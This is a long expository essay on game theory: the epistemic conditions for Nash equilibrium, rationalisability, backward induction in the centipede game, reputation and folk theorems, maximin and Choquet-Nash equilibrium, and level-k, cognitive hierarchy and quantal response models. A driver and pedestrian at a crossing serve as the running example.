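*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* offers a different defence of common priors. It extends de Finetti's test, on which a rational person avoids bets that are certain to lose, from one person to a group. If the players reveal their probabilities and utilities to each other by accepting gambles, and leave no opportunity for a sure profit at the group's expense, their beliefs can fit a common prior, though their choices may be statistically dependent. This defence assumes more than rationality, because the players learn what the others believe by watching which gambles they accept.

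### What the players would have to know

Common knowledge of rationality matters less for Nash equilibrium than many game theorists had assumed. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, start from an observation that is nearly the definition of the term. If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

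Their main results are about players who don't know what the others will do but assign probabilities to it, called conjectures. If there are two players, Ann and Bob, and each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational and what the other's conjecture is, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This is because Bob knows that Ann is rational and knows her conjecture, so any act of hers to which he gives a positive probability must be a best reply to that conjecture. In the same way, any act of Bob's to which Ann gives a positive probability must be a best reply to his conjecture. Neither player needs to know that the other knows these things.

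With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players must still know each other's payoffs and know that the others are rational, but they must also have a common prior, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. To show why the prior matters, Aumann and Brandenburger add a third player, Matt, to a symmetric version of matching pennies. Matt can take 2 for certain or bet that the other two will match, which pays 3 if they do and nothing otherwise. Everybody thinks each of the other two is equally likely to play heads or tails. But Matt also thinks they have a 3/4 chance of matching, so the bet is worth 9/4 to him and he takes it. All three are rational, and all of this is common knowledge. Yet in a Nash equilibrium the two would choose independently, the chance of a match would be 1/2, and the bet would be worth only 3/2.

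These are sufficient conditions, and people can also end up in a Nash equilibrium by accident. The conditions require each player to know what the others expect. That is a lot to know about someone, but Aumann and Brandenburger suggest one way it could happen. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. The example is sensible, but the salesman's forecast is a human model in the ordinary sense, because it comes from records of past customers.

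### Rationalisability

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked which strategies players could choose given only common knowledge of rationality, and reached the same answer. Ann can play a strategy only if it is a best reply to some belief about Bob. That belief can give positive probability only to strategies that are best replies to some belief Bob could hold about Ann, and so on without end. A strategy that meets this condition at every level is rationalisable. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* credits Tan and Werlang, and Bernheim, with formal proofs that rationalisability is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

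In a game with finitely many strategies, one can find the rationalisable ones by elimination. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players' strategies. Each later round removes every strategy that is a best reply only to beliefs involving strategies already removed. The process ends when a round removes nothing.

Knowing that people are rational, and knowing their payoffs, is sometimes enough to predict exactly what they will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing to confess is never a best reply, so two rational prisoners both confess. Suppose instead that the second prisoner's payoffs make the second want to do whatever the first does. The second's own rationality no longer settles the choice. But if the second knows the first's payoffs and knows that the first is rational, the second can predict that the first will confess, and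 will confess too.

In matching pennies, rationality alone rules out no strategy. Ann can play heads if she gives a probability of at least 1/3 to Bob playing heads. Bob can play heads if he gives at least 2/3 to Ann playing tails. Ann can play tails if she gives at least 2/3 to Bob playing tails, and Bob can play tails if he gives at least 1/3 to Ann playing heads. This returns us to Ann playing heads, so the same reasoning can repeat for ever.

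In an example from Bernheim, each player has four strategies, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose their second. Their first and third strategies are also rationalisable, through a chain of beliefs much like the one in matching pennies, but the fourth is not. If both players use only their first and third strategies, with an equal chance of outguessing each other, each can expect a payoff of 3.5, compared with 3 in the equilibrium. So a game can have a unique Nash equilibrium without having a unique solution, and the players may even have some reason to avoid the equilibrium.

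Bernheim also describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two people each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. The sensible choice is 1. But 50 is a best reply to 51, which is a best reply to 52, and so on, so every number is rationalisable. The sillier choices can be excluded by assuming that players are never quite certain what others will do. Bernheim explores refinements of this kind, which he presents as requirements of plausibility that go beyond rationality.

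Such results also arise in a broad class of games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as prices or quantities. Bernheim proves that infinitely many strategies in these games are rationalisable unless the Nash equilibrium is unique and stable in a demanding sense. He writes that whether a player should expect an opponent to follow convention or try something clever is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

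Under common knowledge of rationality, Ann has no evidence from which to forecast what Bob will do. His choice depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. She could still pick a probability, on the grounds that all forecasts are subjective, but she would have nothing to base it on. Sugden contrasts her with a meteorologist asked for the chance of rain in Norwich in ten days' time. Experts may disagree about the answer, but each can point to climate records, current air pressures and a theory of how weather develops. Real people are in a better position than Ann, because they may have played against the same opponent before, or against similar people. They can then base their forecasts on observation, but they are no longer deriving them from rationality.

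### The centipede game

When players move in turn, it seems possible to stop the regress, because the last player to move has nobody left to predict. In Sugden's short version of Rosenthal's centipede game, Ann moves first and can stop or continue. If she continues, she pays £1 to the bank and the bank pays £10 to Bob. Bob then has the same choice, except that the £10 goes to Ann. Ann has the last move, with the same choice she had at the start.

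| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first move | 0 | 0 |
| Bob stops at the second move | −1 | 10 |
| Ann stops at the third move | 9 | 9 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 19 |

Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. At the third move, Ann would stop, because 9 is more than 8. Bob can foresee this at the second move, so he would stop and take 10 rather than continue and get 9. Ann can foresee that at the first move, so she stops and gets 0 rather than −1. This method gives a definite forecast, but both players miss the chance to get 9 each, and people who play such games in experiments often continue for a while.

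Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in every game in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Other theorists had already doubted the reasoning. Ann stops because of what Bob would do if she continued. But if she continued, Bob would have seen her make a move that, according to the argument, no rational person would make in these circumstances, and it is unclear what he should then believe about her.

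In his analysis of this case, Sugden replaces common knowledge with a common belief in rationality that the players keep until something contradicts it. If Ann continues at the first move, she contradicts it, and Bob might reasonably conclude that she is irrational. Let p be the probability he then gives to her continuing again at the third move. Bob gets 10 by stopping and an expected 9(1 − p) + 19p = 9 + 10p by continuing, so he should continue if p is above 1/10. If Ann expects him to continue, she should continue at the first move and then stop at the third with 9.

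Ann's decision to stop at once is therefore rational only if she thinks p is probably low. In Reinhard Selten's model, irrational moves are random slips. If Ann's first move was a slip and she slips only 1% of the time, Bob expects 9.1 from continuing, so he stops. But if Bob thinks that someone who continues once is generous or careless by disposition and has an even chance of doing it again, he expects 14 from continuing. The payoffs and the definition of rationality are the same in both cases. The cases differ in what Sugden calls "a theory of irrational behaviour", and the assumption of common belief in rationality implicitly includes such a theory.

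*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1997) shows that, within Aumann's framework, the minimal condition for backward induction is that each player knows the others will be rational at later moves, whether or not they were rational at earlier ones. So Bob has to be sure that Ann will stop at the third move even if he has just watched her make a mistake at the first. He might be right, but judging that would require some knowledge of Ann.

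Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, replies with an argument that avoids asking what Bob would do after a surprise. He assumes only that, at the start, the players have common knowledge that every move they actually make will be rational. If the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were the third, Bob would have continued at the second, knowing that the game would go no further than Ann's next turn and that he would get 9. Stopping would have given him 10, so his move would be irrational, which contradicts the assumption. If the latest move were the second, Ann would have continued at the first, knowing that Bob would stop and leave her with −1, when she could have stopped and had 0. This also contradicts the assumption, so the game ends at the first move.

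This shows that the game can't go on longer if the players' rationality is common knowledge. The result is specific to the centipede game, and Aumann notes that the weaker assumption is not enough for backward induction in general. But it doesn't show that two rational players will have this common knowledge. If Ann believes that Bob would probably continue, then continuing is her best choice, and the definition of rationality doesn't rule out that belief.

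The dispute is now partly about what words mean. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, Halpern (2016) compares Aumann's theorem with Robert Stalnaker's result that common knowledge of rationality does *not* imply backward induction. He shows that Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently, and that each is right on his own reading. Ken Binmore, who had questioned backward induction since 1987, argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified by suitably reinterpreting "knowledge".

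### Several equilibria

The premise of a unique solution has even less support in the many games that have more than one equilibrium. The two friends who forgot to say which café they would meet at are in such a game. Sugden finds that in a game with the same structure, common knowledge of rationality gives neither player a starting point for choosing, even though one option is better for both. Each friend's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of forecast.

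Rational people can get stuck in the worse equilibrium. Myerson describes a game in which two people meet and each chooses to be friendly or aggressive. Each gets 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that one gets 40 and the other gets 0. Being friendly is the better choice only if the other person is friendly with a probability above 2/3. Myerson imagines two islands where people meet in pairs every day to play this game. Everybody expects friendliness on one island and aggression on the other. The islanders all have the same preferences and are equally rational, but those on the second island are much poorer. A visitor who knew only the payoffs and that the islanders were rational could not tell which island this was.

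In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten proposed a rule that selects one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. According to Myerson, Schelling had already answered this kind of proposal by arguing that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everybody accepted it. A player would still have to find out whether other people had accepted Harsanyi and Selten's rule.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought that people often solve such problems using details that the payoff table omits. Suppose two people win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". The table is symmetrical, but he guessed that most people would say "heads", and Sugden cites a later experiment that supported his guess. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point, and it depends on who is playing. Bernheim recalls Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without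 having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building, so two natives will meet, and so will two tourists. But where should a native go to meet a tourist, if each knows the other's habit?

Schelling held that "some essential part of the study of mixed-motive games is necessarily empirical", where mixed-motive games are those in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. He thought that observation was needed to work out the principles of good play, as well as to learn how people actually play. In a game of pure conflict, a player can reason alone and try to give nothing away. But in a mixed-motive game the players have to reach some understanding, and an analyst cannot deduce which hints they will pick up any more than one can prove that a joke is funny. Schelling asked whether two people looking at the same ink blot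 could settle on the same picture in it if each knew that the other was trying to. The only way to find out is to try it, and if they can, advice that assumes they can't would be bad advice.

Even with common knowledge of rationality, the driver and the pedestrian at the crossing can still collide. The driver can go, expecting the pedestrian to stop because the pedestrian expects the car to go. The pedestrian can cross, expecting the car to wait because the driver expects pedestrians to cross. Neither will find a contradiction in this reasoning. Common knowledge of rationality implies that people play only rationalisable strategies. This gives a full prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but at the crossing it allows any q between 0 and 1. Even where it does yield a prediction, we must first establish that these particular people are rational and know this about each other, which is a fact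 about them that no theory of rational choice contains.

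## Choosing when others may not be rational

Some pedestrians are drunk or looking at their phones, and a driver often can't tell which ones from a distance. The people at such a crossing therefore don't have common knowledge of rationality. A driver can allow for careless pedestrians by predicting what they will do, which means assuming they are irrational in a particular way. Or the driver can guard against the worst they might do, without predicting what they will do.

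### A particular kind of irrational player

Suppose Ann and Bob play the Prisoner's Dilemma 1,000 times and both know when it will end. Backward induction from the last round implies that they should confess every time. Yet people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least part of such a game by refusing to confess, and they earn more as a result.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain this by giving Bob a small doubt about Ann. He thinks she is almost certainly an ordinary rational player, but there is a small probability δ that she can only play Tit for Tat. A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did in the round before. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 more per round than mutual confession, and cooperating alone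 pays 2 less. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. If Ann confesses just after Bob has cooperated, she reveals that she is not a Tit for Tat player. Both then confess for the rest of the game.
2. With n rounds left, Bob can cooperate until Ann first confesses, and confess from then on. He can expect this to earn him at least δn − 2 more than mutual confession would. If δ is 10% and 100 rounds remain, that is 8.
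3. A rational Ann can imitate Tit for Tat. She then earns about as much as Bob, because she repeats each of his moves one round later. If she confesses first instead, she gains at most 2 in that round and nothing afterwards.
4. So while enough rounds remain, Ann is certain to imitate Tit for Tat, and Bob has a good reason to cooperate.

If δ is 10%, "enough" means more than 122 rounds. Leaving aside equilibria that the players could improve on without making either worse off, Ann and Bob cooperate for at least the first 877 of their 1,000 rounds. They probably cooperate for longer, since Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. The number of rounds in which anybody confesses has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game.

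Even if Bob knows that Ann is not a Tit for Tat player, she still has a reason to keep pretending to be one, and he has a reason to play along, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: Experimental Evidence*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well.

A small chance of irrationality is not enough to produce cooperation. The kind of irrationality also matters, and Bob may have no reason to suspect Tit for Tat in particular. Kreps and colleagues also try a player who enjoys mutual cooperation so much that confessing against a cooperator is no longer tempting. If only one of the two players might be like this, both confess in every round. If each suspects it of the other, cooperation becomes possible, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation.

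Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) generalise the point in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, with a suitably chosen irrational type, a sufficiently long two-player game has an equilibrium that approximates any given feasible pair of average payoffs above the minimax. This holds however small the probability of irrationality is.

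For example, suppose Bob always cooperates, while Ann cooperates in three rounds out of four and confesses in the fourth. Ann averages 3.25 per round and Bob 2.25. This unequal arrangement can be sustained if each player has a small chance of being someone who follows the schedule until either player departs from it, and then always confesses. If the game is long enough, a rational Bob keeps cooperating until near the end, even in the rounds when Ann confesses, because departing from the schedule would end the rounds in which both cooperate.

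An analyst who assumes "a small chance of irrationality" can therefore get equal cooperation, exploitation or something in between, and the result depends mostly on how the irrational type is assumed to behave. Fudenberg and Maskin still see a use for the approach, because we can judge an equilibrium by how believable its irrational type is. Tit for Tat is believable because it is simple and had won a tournament of strategies for this game run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Someone committed to being exploited every fourth round seems far less likely. These judgements, however, rely on our experience of people.

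Sometimes a much vaguer assumption is enough. For example, a taxi firm might meet different pedestrians every day, all of whom know how its drivers have behaved so far. The firm would most like to commit itself to always going, because pedestrians would then stop and each crossing would be worth 10 to it. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a result that covers such cases. If pedestrians give any positive probability to the firm being committed in this way, a sufficiently patient firm averages close to 10 or better in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other irrational types the pedestrians have in mind. The firm still needs to know that this probability is positive, but not how large it is. Manea (2016), in the lecture slides *Reputation*, presents the result as overturning the folk theorem, the usual name for results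 showing that almost any outcome is possible.

### Maximin

A person can follow the maximin rule without predicting what others will do, by choosing the act whose worst possible result is best. The rule suits two-person zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. If the fugitive at the bridges settles on any single bridge, the worst case is certain death, but the equilibrium mixture gives him the same chance of survival, just under 60%, wherever the pursuer waits. A pursuer who uses the right mixture can hold him to that figure, so against such a pursuer the fugitive loses nothing by being cautious. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has strategies like these.

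In 1956 Daniel Ellsberg objected to this advice in an article about a "reluctant duelist". Maximin protects the fugitive from a good pursuer but does not exploit a bad one's mistakes. If the pursuer always waits at the safe bridge, a fugitive who keeps to the mixture misses the much better odds that the rocks offer.

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) offer a new argument for equilibrium play in two-person zero-sum games. Suppose we mark some of each player's acts as plausible, both in the game and in every smaller game that results from deleting acts. Brandl and Brandt require that all of a player's plausible acts be best replies to a single belief about the opponent, and that plausible acts stay plausible when we delete implausible ones. In almost every such game, only one marking meets both conditions, and its plausible acts are exactly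 those that players use in the Nash equilibrium.

The players don't have to know that their opponents are rational, but they must share the understanding that plausibility survives deletion. The result also doesn't specify how often to use each plausible act, so a player still has some room to exploit a weak opponent. The result determines less outside zero-sum games. In the crossing example, the two conditions allow any of the three equilibria, and Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among them as a matter of convention.

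Maximin can do badly when the other person is not an enemy. At the crossing, a driver and a pedestrian who follow it both wait and get 0, although either could safely have gone first. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, find the same gridlock in a similar game between an autonomous vehicle and a father and daughter.

Robots that plan around people can get stuck in much the same way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes how overly conservative predictions about everyone nearby can make every path through a crowd seem blocked, so the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) also counts milder cases, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. Robots in one study stopped completely at 0.55 people per square metre, but the 2024 paper cites another study in which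 performance was already three times worse at lower densities. A robot can also freeze despite perfect predictions of each person's path if its planner has no model of how people and robots make room for each other.

Lanzetti and colleagues propose a compromise in which each player guards only against behaviour within a chosen distance of the equilibrium. A distance of zero gives a Nash equilibrium, and a large enough distance gives maximin. In their example, an intermediate distance leads the vehicle to slow down while the family waits. This outcome seems sensible, and neither a Nash equilibrium nor maximin would produce it. Somebody still has to choose the distance, and a good choice depends on how far people tend to stray from the equilibrium.

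### Choquet-Nash equilibrium

Rothe (2010), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in normal form games*, combines a forecast of rational people with a worst case for everyone else. Let e be the probability that the other player is not rational. A rational player then values an act a at

V(a) = (1 − e) × u(a, s*) + e × min u(a, s)

where s* is what a rational opponent does, and the minimum covers every act s open to the opponent. In a Choquet-Nash equilibrium, each rational player's strategy has the highest value by this formula, given the other's. If e is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If e is 1, each player simply follows maximin. Rothe proves that every finite two-player game has at least one such equilibrium for every e, provided that players can use mixed strategies. The proof uses the same kind of fixed-point argument that Nash used. Eichberger and Kelsey found the same two extremes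 for a related concept in *Non-Additive Beliefs and Game Theory*, with equilibria close to Nash when uncertainty is small and maximin when it is total.

The name comes from the mathematician Gustave Choquet, who showed how to take averages with weights that don't add up like probabilities. Rothe needs such weights to represent complete ignorance. Suppose you know nothing about an irrational pedestrian except that they will either cross or stop. Rothe gives "cross" and "stop" a weight of 0 each, and "cross or stop" a weight of 1. A bet that pays 2 if the pedestrian crosses is then worth 0, and so is a bet that pays 2 if they stop. No ordinary probability could give both results, because the chances of crossing and stopping have to add up to 1. Many people do seem to think a little like this. In an example of Ellsberg's, they prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than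 one with an unknown mix, whether the winning colour is red or black.

Rothe objects to giving each act of an irrational person the same probability, because the answer would then depend on how we list the acts. If rational pedestrians stop, and irrational ones cross or stop with probability 1/2 each, the driver should go if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If we split "cross" into crossing with the left foot first and crossing with the right foot first, each of the three acts gets 1/3, so crossing gets 2/3 and the threshold drops to 3/22, or about 14%. At an e of 15%, the driver should go under the first list but not under the second. The worst case is the same under both lists.

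Kreps and colleagues choose a specific type of irrational player, and Rothe has a more basic objection to this. A theory of rational play treats every other way of playing as irrational but doesn't predict which one an irrational person will choose, so a rational player should treat all of them as possible. He also points out that Kreps and colleagues give their irrational "type" a full set of beliefs about everyone else's beliefs, which is a lot to expect of someone irrational.

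We can now apply the definition to the crossing, with the same e for both players and no mixed strategies. In (Go, Stop), rational pedestrians stop, so the driver's calculation is the earlier one with e in place of the probability that the pedestrian crosses. Going is worth 10 − 110e, so the driver is content to go as long as e is at most 1/11. The pedestrian is content to stop at any e, because crossing would lead to a collision if the driver is rational and might lead to one if the driver is irrational.

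In (Wait, Cross), the pedestrian faces the greater danger. Crossing is worth 5 − 1005e, so the pedestrian crosses only if e is at most 1/201. If e is above 1/11, neither player will move, even when sure that a rational opponent will wait.

| Probability e that the other is irrational | Equilibria in definite choices |
|---|---|
| Below 1/201 | (Go, Stop) and (Wait, Cross) |
| Between 1/201 and 1/11 | (Go, Stop) |
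| Above 1/11 | (Wait, Stop) |

(Wait, Stop) is not a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who was certain that the pedestrian would stop should go. Maximin produces this gridlock too, but Rothe's rule produces it only when irrational people are common enough, so traffic flows when e is small.

The rule can also recommend an act that common knowledge of rationality excludes. In one of Rothe's games, Ann can take 0 for certain or make a move that gives her 1 if Bob avoids a foolish act and −99 if he commits it. Bob always does better by avoiding it, so if Ann knows that he is rational, she should make the move. Under Rothe's rule, she should make it only if e is at most 1/100. This caution about strangers seems right to me, and eliminating strategies that no rational person would use cannot capture it.

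Similarly, firms that compete by setting their output produce less under Rothe's rule than in the Nash equilibrium, in case an irrational rival oversupplies the market.

In zero-sum games, whether a Nash equilibrium survives depends on when a player applies the worst case. Rothe's main definition applies it to each act separately, as if the irrational opponent might do the worst thing after the player has randomized. Mixing then gives no protection from that opponent, and a Nash equilibrium may fail even at a tiny e. A stronger version applies the worst case to the mixture as a whole. Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game then survives at any e, because the maximin mixture is a best choice against both rational and irrational opponents. The two versions agree at the crossing.

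### What the driver still has to assume

Rothe's driver has no theory of what irrational pedestrians do, but the advice still depends on assumptions about people, most obviously the value of e. A driver who expects rational pedestrians to stop should go if e is 5% and wait if it is 15%, and only experience of pedestrians can show which figure is closer. Rothe also assumes that both players have the same e and that each knows this. Even then, the driver may need to predict what rational pedestrians will do, because there are two equilibria when e is below 1/201, and the driver should go in one and wait in the other.

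The list of possible acts matters too. Suppose the driver adds the possibility that a pedestrian robs a stationary car, in which case a waiting driver would lose 200 and a moving one nothing. The worst case is now −200 for waiting and still −100 for going. If rational pedestrians stop, Rothe's rule recommends going at every e, however many irrational people there are. A driver who used expected utility would give robbery a small probability and mostly ignore it. Under Rothe's rule, the driver can ignore robbery only by leaving it off the list, presumably based on a forecast that it will hardly ever happen.

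The third assumption is that players dislike this kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium* (2009), Rothe calls this "an empirical assumption about rational players" and denies that rationality requires it. The evidence is mixed. In *Attitudes to ambiguity in one-shot normal-form games* (2011), Ivanov classified 22% of subjects in the main treatment as averse to ambiguity, 46% as neutral and 32% as attracted to it. In *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* (2017), Kelsey and le Roux found that attitudes depended on the context and that ambiguity affected people more in games than in bets on draws from urns.

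Drivers may know their own attitude, but they also need to know the pedestrian's. When e is 5%, (Wait, Cross) stops being an equilibrium only because the pedestrian fears the worst from irrational drivers. A pedestrian who hoped for the best would still cross, and (Wait, Cross) would remain an equilibrium.

According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), ambiguity in games lies in the players' conjectures about each other, which the formal description of a game does not determine. The paper quotes the economist Massimo Marinacci, who traces such beliefs to past experience, communication before play and cultural norms, all of which are facts about particular people.

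Rothe defends his assumptions as weaker than a point forecast, and in an important respect they are. If rational pedestrians stop, going is worth at least 10 − 110e whatever the irrational ones do. The driver doesn't need an exact e, because knowing it is below 1/11 is enough. Someone who assumes a specific irrational type gets no such guarantee if the type is wrong. Rothe concedes that extreme aversion to uncertainty is "rather crude", but argues that any narrower belief would be arbitrary without a theory of irrational behaviour or a stable pattern in it.

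Where there is such a pattern, ignoring it can lead to a worse choice. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are irrational, but half of these stop anyway, so only 5% of all pedestrians cross. Under Rothe's rule, going is worth −1, so the driver waits and gets 0. A driver who had counted how many pedestrians cross would go and gain 4.5 on average each time.

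## Measured models of how people play, and machines that use them

The driver who counted how many pedestrians cross did better than the one who prepared for the worst. But a count only helps at similar crossings. A driver in a new town, where the payoffs may be different, needs a rule that uses those payoffs to estimate how likely people are to make each choice. Experimental economists have built such rules by paying people to play games in laboratories and fitting simple formulas to their choices.

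### Guessing games and level-k reasoning

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to name a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to a fixed multiple of the group's average won. The multiple was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round got 20 German marks, about $13.

If the multiple is 2/3, nobody has a reason to name a number above 67, because two thirds of the average can't be higher than that. If everybody sees this, nobody has a reason to go above 45, and so on down to 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Yet in the first round nobody chose 0 when the multiple was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average was 27 with a multiple of 1/2 and 37 with a multiple of 2/3.

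Nagel argues that people start from 50, the average they would expect if everybody chose at random, and take only a few steps from there. With a multiple of 1/2, one step leads to 25, two steps to 12.5 and three to about 6. Almost half of the choices in the 1/2 and 2/3 sessions were close to one or two steps, and at most 10% were at three or more. The best choice in the 1/2 sessions was about 13.5, so choosing 12.5 would have done very well and choosing 0, the equilibrium, rather badly. Choices fell towards 0 in later rounds, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. They seem to have adjusted their guesses based on the last result.

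Level-k models generalise this idea. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, and modellers usually assume they choose at random. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level 1, and so on. The modeller takes the payoffs and level-0 behaviour as given, and estimates the share of people at each level from the data.

At the crossing, a level-0 pedestrian crosses half the time. Going is then worth 10 − 110 × 1/2 = −45 to the driver, so a level-1 driver waits. A level-1 pedestrian faces a driver who goes half the time, which makes crossing worth about −500, and therefore stops. The higher levels follow from these:

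| Level | Driver expects the pedestrian to | Driver | Pedestrian expects the driver to | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | choose at random | waits | choose at random | stops |
| 2 | stop | goes | wait | crosses |
| 3 | cross | waits | go | stops |

Two level-1 players both wait, while two level-2 players both go and collide. A driver should go if the pedestrian is at level 1 or 3 and wait if the pedestrian is at level 2, so changing the estimate of the pedestrian's level by one reverses the driver's best choice. Thinking harder doesn't help, because a level-3 driver waits unnecessarily for a level-1 pedestrian.

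### Cognitive hierarchy

This alternation results partly from assuming that everyone expects all the others to be exactly one level below them. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, found that this assumption gives implausible predictions when people decide whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. It predicts that players at even levels enter when demand is low and stay out when it is high, and that players at odd levels do the opposite. In experiments, about as many people enter as the market can support, even when they play only once.

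In their own model, a player at step k thinks the others are spread over all the lower steps. The share of people at step k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A player at step k knows the relative shares of the lower steps but ignores everyone at step k or above. This player's belief about the share of people at step h is therefore

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

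for each h below k. Players at step 1 or above choose a best reply to these beliefs. The only number to fit is τ. Its median estimate was 1.61 in 24 sets of guessing-game data, and values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new one.

With τ at 1.5, 22% of people are at step 0, 33% at step 1, 25% at step 2 and the remaining 20% higher. A step-2 pedestrian thinks that 40% of drivers choose at random and 60% are at step 1 and wait. The pedestrian therefore sees a 20% chance that the driver goes and stops, because crossing becomes too dangerous at half a percent. Pedestrians at higher steps also stop, because they all believe that at least 22% of drivers choose at random. The only pedestrians who cross are half of those at step 0, or 11% of all pedestrians. This is just above the driver's threshold of 1/11,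 so the driver should wait.

If τ is above 1.7, fewer than 1/11 of pedestrians cross and the driver should go. The advice therefore changes within the range of τ values that Camerer and colleagues found in experiments. It also depends heavily on their assumption that people at step 0 choose at random, which they call a placeholder. If step-0 pedestrians crossed only one time in ten, about 2% of all pedestrians would cross and the driver should clearly go.

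The model has also made some wrong predictions. When only two people play the guessing game with a multiple of 2/3, the lower number always wins, so everyone at step 1 or above should choose 0. With τ at 1.61, that is 80% of players. Camerer and colleagues report that people choose 0 more often in two-player games than in three-player ones, but not nearly as often as the model predicts.

### Centipede games and quantal response

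In McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player can either take the larger of two pots of money, which ends the game, or pass. According to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), a Caltech account of the research in Engineering & Science, the pots started at 40 and 10 cents and doubled with each pass. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the 40 cents at once. If both players pass all four times, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60.

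The players were students who met each opponent only once. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, first players rarely took the money immediately. They did so 7% of the time when the game had four moves, 1% when it had six, and 15% when the stakes were higher. Of 138 players, one took at every opportunity and nine passed at every opportunity. The rest became more likely to take as the pots grew. One player left with $75 after less than an hour, though according to *Engineering & Science*, someone who followed game theory would have made $7.

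McKelvey and Palfrey first explained this by supposing that a few players were altruists. Selfish players would then have a reason to pass early on, much as a rational player imitates Tit for Tat. The model fitted well, so they and Mark Fey tested it with a game in which the two pots began equal. Each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other, so passing created no extra money, and an altruist who cared about the total or about fairness had no reason to pass. More than half of the games still went beyond the first move, although play ended sooner than in the earlier game.

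An explanation based on mistakes fitted both experiments. In the logit version of quantal response, a person chooses act a with probability

P(a) = e^(λ EU(a)) / Σ e^(λ EU(b))

where the sum covers every available act b. The parameter λ measures how sensitive people are to differences in expected utility. If λ is 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always choosing a best reply. With λ at 0.01, a person picks an option that is better by 100 points 73% of the time. This is the same noisily rational choice that many methods for inferring rewards assume.

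A quantal response equilibrium also requires each player's forecast of the others to be correct, including how often they make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proved that such an equilibrium exists. They showed that as the errors in the logit version shrink, its equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and that this usually selects a single Nash equilibrium.

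In the centipede game, passing on the first move costs the first player 20 cents if the opponent then takes. Passing on the last move costs $1.60 for certain, so it should be much rarer than passing on the first. Passing early can also be a sensible gamble, because players know that others sometimes pass by mistake.

The three models take different things as given:

| Model | What the modeller assumes | What the modeller fits |
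|---|---|---|
| Level-k | The behaviour of level 0; everyone else chooses a best reply to the level just below | The share of people at each level |
| Cognitive hierarchy | The behaviour of step 0; everyone else chooses a best reply to all lower steps | τ, the average number of steps |
| Logit quantal response equilibrium | People forecast each other correctly but make mistakes, with costly ones being rarer | λ, the sensitivity to payoffs |

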